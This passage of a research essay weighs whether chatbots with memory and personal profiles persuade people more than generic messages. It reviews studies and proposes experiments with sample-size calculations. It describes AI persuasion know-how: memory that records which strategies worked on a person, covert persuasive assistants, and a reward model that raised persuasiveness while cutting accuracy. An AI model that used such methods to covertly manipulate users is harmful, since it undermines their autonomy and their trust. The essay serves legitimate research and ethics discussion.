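This trial came close to testing whether memory makes a chatbot more persuasive. In the political conversations, the model argued for a policy, and participants rated their support before and after. In other tasks, it discussed moral dilemmas and whether to donate part of a £5 bonus. Roughly 500 people were randomly assigned to have political conversations with a model that had memory, and another 500 with one that didn't, for up to 20 days each. But the 2025 paper covers attachment and wellbeing, and leaves the results on influence for a separate manuscript.

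### What chatbots remember

Commercial chatbots already build user models from conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about people who donated their data. Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of them. About half contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure when making career decisions, and 35% of the 80 participants had health information in their saved memories.

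These records are more personal than the demographic profiles used in most persuasion experiments, and closer to the reasons behind people's opinions. If ChatGPT had saved that Dana worries about her heating bill, it could bring up cost as soon as she mentioned the carbon tax. But people usually give such reasons when asked, so memory would add most when they don't state their real reasons or don't know them.

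A memory designed for persuasion would also store how someone reacted to earlier arguments. *MERIT* (2026) describes such a system, meant for conversations with the same person over several years. It keeps separate records of what they discussed, how trusting and receptive the person is, which strategies worked, and how the person negotiates. The record of which strategies worked would be the most useful for choosing messages.

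It would fill up slowly, though. By the earlier estimate, it could take 192 arguments to find out whether cost or fairness persuades Dana more. In the covert campaign, basic income came up about 2.2 times per person in eight weeks. At that rate, collecting 192 arguments on one issue would take about 13 years. If her answers were much steadier, 40 arguments would be enough, but collecting them would still take almost three years. An assistant could speed this up by learning from her reactions to other subjects.

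### Trust and disclosure over time

An assistant could learn about its users faster if they told it more. In principle, if Dana trusted her assistant, she would tell it more about herself. That would improve its user model and its replies, and better replies would increase her trust.

Parts of this loop have some support. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), people who felt that an AI remembered them disclosed more deeply in the next session, and deeper disclosure predicted a stronger sense of being remembered. The researchers call this pattern tentative, and it's a correlation, so more open people might score higher on both. In the randomized DeepMind experiment, the number of personal details in people's messages grew about 60% faster per session when the chatbot had memory than when it had no personal data. But the average number was only slightly higher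 with memory (3.34 against 3.04), and participants didn't report disclosing more.

Familiarity can also make people say less. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), participants used an emotional support chatbot for two weeks. Their opening accounts of what had happened to them became about 3.4% shorter each day, or roughly a third shorter over the study, even as they rated the chatbot more helpful. They may have learned which details the chatbot needed, in which case shorter messages wouldn't necessarily have made its user model worse.

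It is less certain whether greater trust then makes people easier to persuade. In a month-long study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a measure of people's agreement with the AI during conversations rose from 23.0% to 28.5%. Either trust or habit could explain the rise.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) looked at trust and personalization together in a single session. An assistant argued against experts' advice on a fictional flood barrier, and for some of the 407 participants it explained its points in terms of their job, studies or hobbies. People who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded. But tailoring the explanations didn't increase persuasion through trust, and when the assistant's tone was neutral, it made the arguments less persuasive. Participants rated their trust after the conversation, so some may have trusted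 the assistant because it had convinced them.

This tailoring is superficial, since a hospital analogy doesn't necessarily make an argument about flood barriers more convincing to a nurse. An assistant with months of memory could choose a different argument. None of these studies reports whether such an assistant changes people's opinions more with its memory than without it, so short acquaintance may still explain the small gains.

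## Experiments that could tell a ceiling from a weak user model

Suppose an assistant with a year of memories about Dana changed her mind no more than a chatbot she had never used. A better model with the same memories might still do well. A small gain with one user model never proves that there is a ceiling, because a ceiling would limit every possible user model, including those nobody has built. A large gain over the best uniform message that other researchers could repeat would refute the ceiling explanation for the messages involved.

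A small gain from personal data in persuasion about public policy also might not carry over to decisions about health or money. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that most AI persuasion research concerns public policy and uses participants in the US and UK.

Researchers have already run parts of some of the experiments below. Others develop ideas from Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz. Their research framework covers data from chat histories, tailoring to several traits at once and repeated messages, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026). The rest follow from the arithmetic of gains.

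### How many people it takes

To compare two randomly assigned groups, researchers need about this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the difference the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With a standard deviation of 20 points:

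| Difference to detect (pp) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.43 | 34,000 |
| 1 | 6,300 |
| 2 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 250 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. Adjusting for people's opening scores reduces σ, so fewer people are needed. In the UK studies, the adjusted standard deviation seems to have been about 16 points, which lowers the number needed to detect a 0.43-point difference from 68,000 to a little over 40,000.

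Ruling out a gain requires the same sample sizes. If personal data adds nothing, an experiment with 6,300 people per group has an 80% chance of producing a 95% interval that lies entirely below 1 point. A smaller experiment that finds "no significant difference" may not rule out a gain of several points.

### More data about each person

Researchers could give the same persuader different amounts of information about each participant: nothing, demographics, a two-hour interview, or years of chat logs. Every participant would hand over all of it beforehand, and the researchers would randomize how much the persuader saw. Otherwise, only the chat-log group would be limited to people willing to share their logs.

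If there is a ceiling, the gain from personal data should level off at a low value, perhaps as soon as the persuader has demographics. If thin profiles are the problem, the gain should keep growing as the persuader gets the interview and then the logs.

The main confound is that a model may use a long record badly. If it misses the one useful remark in thousands of pages, the gain will level off even though the record could have helped. Researchers could check for this by having the model predict each person's answers to new questions. If the record improved its predictions but not its persuasion, a ceiling would be more likely. The test would not settle the question, because a model can predict someone's opinions without being able to predict what would change them.

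The length of a record might also change how a model behaves. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy (the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear), controls for this. Some of its conditions place a long technical conversation before the test question, while others use an equally long conversation that reveals a persona. A persuasion experiment could similarly pad the shorter profiles with irrelevant text.

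Akbulut and colleagues ran a smaller version, comparing a chatbot without personal data to one with a profile from a survey and one with memory. The survey took a median of 26 minutes. They planned for 380 people per group, enough to detect effects of 0.30 standard deviations, or 6 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 20. A gain of 0.43 points on that scale would be about 0.02 standard deviations, far smaller than the study was designed to detect. The study also did not measure persuasion directly.

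An experiment would need about 6,400 people to detect 2-point steps between four levels of data, six times as many as Park and colleagues interviewed for their simulations. It would be cheaper to interview 800 people, have each discuss eight issues, and randomize how much data the persuader gets in each conversation. This design also produces 6,400 conversations, but it assumes that one conversation doesn't affect how people respond to the next.

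### A better model with the same data

Researchers could also test the weak-model reading by comparing a weaker and a stronger model, each with and without the same profiles. If there is a ceiling, the profiles should add about the same small amount to both models, even if the stronger one is more persuasive overall. If current models make poor use of good profiles, the profiles should add more to the stronger model.

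However, a stronger model may also learn more from the conversation itself, so a profile could add less to its performance even though the model is better at using personal information. Using single messages would avoid this problem.

The same instruction can also affect models differently. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. In their first experiment, GPT-4.1 shifted support by 17.1 percentage points with a plain instruction to persuade, but by 12.7 points with an instruction to use information. The other three models in that experiment were slightly more persuasive with the information instruction. An instruction to use a profile might likewise help one model and hurt another, whatever the profile contained.

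Chen and colleagues didn't vary personal data, so their experiments can't show whether better models gain more from it. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* personalized the texts from every model in the same way, and its only generic text was a neutral one for the control group. Measuring how much the profiles added would also require a generic persuasive text from each model.

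Comparing two gains takes four groups, each twice as large as those in the table above. Showing that a profile adds 1 point more to one model than to another would therefore take about 50,000 people, while showing a 2-point difference would take about 12,600.

The UK data could provide a first answer without new participants. In their first study, Hackenburg and colleagues randomized personal data across 13 models, ranging from half a billion parameters to at least 405 billion. Among models the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, persuasiveness rose by 1.83 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. Their replication materials are public, so others could check whether the gain from personal data also rose with computing power. The answer would be imprecise, and today's models are far more capable than those in the study.

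### Somebody else's profile

An experiment with correct, absent and swapped profiles can show whether a persuader is using the data at all. Researchers have run versions of it with political messages and donation appeals. In a population made up equally of people like Dana and people like Omar, choosing between the two carbon tax messages would give these results:

| Profile used to choose the message | Average effect (points) |
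|---|---|
| The person's own | 7.5 |
| None (best uniform message) | 6 |
| A random person's | 5.5 |
| The opposite type's | 3.5 |

The swapped profile should come from a random participant. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* used a profile of the opposite type, which makes a mismatch easier to detect but exaggerates the harm an ordinary mistake would do.

If all three groups respond alike, either the persuader is ignoring the profiles or the profiles contain nothing useful, and the experiment provides little evidence about a ceiling. If swapped profiles do worse than no profile but correct ones do no better, the persuader is changing its messages in ways that affect persuasion, and a good general message already achieves most of the benefit. That would support a ceiling for this kind of message. If correct profiles clearly do better than none, that would support the weak-model explanation,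 especially if richer profiles increased the difference.

The main confound is that people may notice errors in a swapped profile. If a chatbot asks Omar about a daughter he doesn't have, he may stop trusting it, and the swapped profile will do badly for reasons unrelated to the argument. Researchers could tell the chatbot to use the profile only to choose arguments and never to mention it. With three groups, detecting 2-point differences would take about 4,800 people.

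### A persuader that cannot listen

The chatbots without profiles in the UK experiments could still learn from what people told them. Measuring the full gain from personalization requires a comparison chatbot that avoids learning from the conversation without becoming rude or boring.

One solution is to divide the work between two models. The first selects the next argument, and the second puts it into words and answers questions. Researchers would then randomly assign people to one of three versions:

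- The selecting model never sees the person's replies and works through a list of arguments in the order that did best in a pretest.
- It reads the replies and chooses its arguments accordingly.
- It reads the replies and also has a profile.

If there is a ceiling, all three should be about equally persuasive. If the UK comparison masked a large gain, the fixed list should do clearly worse than the other two. The experiment would also show where any gain comes from. If reading the replies helped a lot and the profile added little, personalization would be valuable, but a persuader could get most of that value from a few minutes of conversation.

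The main confound is that a chatbot following a list may seem inattentive even if it answers politely. The model that writes the replies might also adapt the arguments more than it should, so researchers would have to check the transcripts. Detecting a 2-point difference between versions would again require about 1,600 people per version.

Argyle et al. and Hackenburg et al. compared single messages with conversations, but the two differ in much more than whether the AI can use what the person says. Their results therefore don't show how much of a conversation's effect comes from choosing arguments to suit the person.

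### Many arguments for each person

All of these experiments test a particular persuader. Researchers could instead measure how much people differ in their responses to the same arguments. That variation would limit how much any user model could improve persuasion with those arguments.

Suppose that the distance someone moves after reading an argument is the sum of four things: the argument's average effect, the person's general persuadability, the person's particular response to that argument, and noise. Only the particular response matters for choosing a message. If its standard deviation is b, the gain from a perfect user model with two equally good messages is

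gain = b/√π ≈ 0.56 × b

In the earlier invented population of varied people, b is 2.24 points and the gain is 1.26. In the population of similar people, b is 0.76 and the gain is 0.43. If there is a ceiling, b should be small in the experiment. If user models are weak, b should be large, even if no existing profile can predict who responds to what.

Researchers could ask people to read 20 short arguments, each on a different issue, half about cost and half about fairness, and to rate their opinion before and after each one. They would then check whether people who moved further after the cost arguments than after the fairness arguments on ten of the issues also did so on the other ten. If they did, the difference would reflect a real preference rather than noise.

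This can work even though 20 arguments are far too few to measure Dana's own preference, because the researchers only need to know how much such preferences vary across the population. With the noise assumed earlier, roughly 900 people reading 20 arguments each would be enough to distinguish the varied population from the similar one. With four arguments each, it would take about 37,000 people.

The method detects people's consistent preferences for a kind of argument, but misses a person's reaction to one particular argument. To capture those reactions, researchers could give a second group neutral texts and compare how erratically each group's opinions move from one text to the next. If people react very differently to the same persuasive argument, opinions should move more erratically in the group that reads persuasive texts.

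With 1,000 people per group and 20 texts each, finding no extra variation would typically rule out a gain of more than about 2 points from choosing between two such arguments. This limit is loose, but it would apply even to a perfect user model. It would hold only for the arguments tested and if their effects roughly followed a bell curve.

The main confound is that reading 20 arguments changes how people respond. They may get tired or start to guess what the researchers want. Persuasive texts might also make people answer more carefully than neutral ones do, which would hide some of the variation.

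This design follows from the arithmetic. Shchetkina and Berman note that differences between people are useful only if they appear in recorded traits or in repeated observations of the same person, but everyone in their flu-shot data received at most one message. *Talk2AI* (2026) comes closer, with a dataset of repeated persuasive conversations over four weeks that includes participants' psychological profiles and a measure of persuasion after each session. However, each person discussed only one topic, such as climate change or math anxiety, with one of four models.

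Many people in the UK data also had more than one conversation, so researchers could test whether people who are persuadable on one issue are persuadable on others. That would help with audience selection, but it wouldn't show which arguments suit which people.

### Spouses as user models

A person can also serve as a user model. Dana's husband, for example, knows things about her that no questionnaire covers. If he can't choose a better argument for her than the one that works best on people in general, a long record of her life is less likely to help much.

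Researchers could have an AI write ten messages and ask him to pick the one most likely to persuade Dana. She would receive either his choice or the message that had done best in a pretest, without knowing how it was chosen. This would separate his knowledge of her from their relationship. If he argued with her himself, she might agree because she trusts him, or refuse because they have had the same argument for years.

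The spouses' choices should beat the best uniform message if user models have been too weak, but not if there is a ceiling. Detecting a 2-point advantage would take about 1,600 couples per group.

The main confound is that someone can know a person well without knowing what would change their mind. For example, spouses might pick the message they themselves find most convincing. Paying them for success would at least make them try. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in their study of expert persuaders, offering a bonus of £15 per conversation multiplied by the persuader's effectiveness relative to the AI's.

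If researchers did want to use live conversations between friends or spouses, they should compare them with conversations between ordinary strangers, not with professionals. None of the persuaders in that study knew their audience, and the ordinary strangers moved people by 4.7 points.

### Learning from results for weeks

A persuader could also learn about Dana by trying different messages and seeing how she responds. To test this harmlessly, researchers could recruit people who want to walk more and have agreed to let a chatbot encourage them. Their phones would count their steps, and each morning a learning program would choose what kind of message to send.

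The program would learn what works on each person in one group. In the other group, it would send everyone the same message but keep improving it by learning what works best on average. If there is a ceiling, both groups should walk about equally far throughout. If the problem is that user models haven't learned from results, the group with individual learning should start to walk farther than the other as the weeks pass.

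If people's average daily steps have a standard deviation of 2,000, the usual sample-size formula gives about 1,600 people per group to detect a difference of 200 steps. A 2-point difference with a standard deviation of 20 points requires the same number, because the ratio is the same.

Learning about one person takes much longer. Suppose Dana's daily steps vary with a standard deviation of 3,000. After eight weeks, with 28 days of each of two kinds of message, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 800 steps. The program could confidently tell which kind worked better for her only if the difference were at least about 1,600 steps a day. So even if the program gained nothing from personalizing in eight weeks, it might in a longer trial. It could also learn faster by combining her results with those of similar people.

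The main confound is variety. A program that adapts to each person may change its messages more often, and people may pay more attention because the messages are less repetitive. The comparison program should therefore vary its messages just as much. These participants also already want to walk, so a small gain wouldn't show that there is a ceiling for changing political opinions.

Researchers have trained a model on measured opinion change and have run a persuasive assistant for weeks, but in separate studies. The UK reward model was trained on opinion changes across many people's conversations, not on one person's reactions over weeks. Velez and colleagues ran their covert assistant for eight weeks with a fixed instruction. They refined that instruction automatically before the trial, but the method rewarded bringing up basic income often and naturally, not changing opinions.

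### Signatures, donations and later surveys

Any of these experiments could also measure what people do, and what they think months later. If there is a ceiling, personal data should also add little to these outcomes. If attitude scales are too crude to detect the gain from personal data, that gain should be larger for actions, or last longer than the rest of the persuasive effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured signatures and donations in their petition experiments, so adding a randomized profile would be straightforward. Ratings of the chatbot can't replace these measures, because in experiments described in *Sensed but Not Told*, a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations.

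Detecting an effect on a yes-or-no action takes more people. In the formula, σ² becomes p × (1 − p), where p is the share of people who act. If 30% of people sign a petition without personalization, detecting an increase of 2 percentage points takes about 8,200 people per group.

Follow-ups need even larger samples. In their first UK study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If a 2-point gain faded to 40%, detecting the remaining 0.8 points would take about 9,800 people per group. In the study of expert persuaders, only about 15% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained after ten months. If the 2-point gain faded that much, detecting it would take about 70,000 people per group, so a long follow-up makes sense mainly for treatments with large immediate gains. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four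 weeks after their experiment, but canceled it because the initial effect was so small.

The main confound is dropout. If personalization annoys some people and they skip the later survey, their absence will make personalization look more effective than it was. Researchers can compare dropout rates between groups, but equal rates don't guarantee that the same kinds of people left.

### Consent and the risk of building a better persuader

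People who know that a chatbot may try to persuade them can be on their guard, which makes an experiment less realistic. Velez and colleagues told participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, and they list this among the reasons their experiment may have understated what a determined company could do. The Reddit experiment avoided this problem by not telling people about the study, but that gave them no chance to refuse.

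A reasonable compromise is to describe all the treatments a participant might receive, without revealing which one they will get, and explain everything afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues told all participants, including those who had dropped out, which version of the chatbot they had used. Participants could then ask the researchers to permanently delete their survey answers, messages and results. When the outcome is a real signature, researchers should also offer to withdraw it, since someone may regret signing once they learn how the chatbot persuaded them.

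Rich profiles contain information about people who never agreed to take part. Dana's chat logs may describe her mother's illness, and her husband may reveal things she would rather keep private. Participants could remove such passages before handing over their logs, but this would make the profile less detailed. In the experiment with couples, researchers could record only which message was chosen, without asking why.

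The hardest problem is that an experiment to test whether a powerful personal persuader is possible may create one. The UK reward model increased the effect of a small, 8-billion-parameter open model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use the same method. Across the open models, the reward model also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. A program that learned from each person's reactions for weeks could be even more persuasive, which would make it more useful to someone with a harmful goal.

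The designs differ a lot in how much they would help someone build a persuasive AI. Swapping profiles or asking spouses to choose a message requires no new persuasive technology. Giving each person many arguments doesn't either, but it produces records of who responded to what, which are the data someone would need to train a persuasive AI. Researchers could publish their estimate of b and keep the individual records on a secure server, where others could check the analysis without copying the data.

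Giving the learning program a harmless goal protects the participants, but the skill it learns may still be harmful. A program that learns to get Dana out for a walk may also learn something about how to sell her shoes. It makes sense to start with a small pilot and agree in advance on what would stop the trial. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, and they changed its instructions before the main study.

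Companies that run chatbots already have the chat logs. Whenever they change the memory feature, they could compare users with and without it and not publish the results. Teeny told Kellogg Insight that big technology companies will have to hold themselves accountable and give up some profit to protect people, which he called "a pretty tall order".
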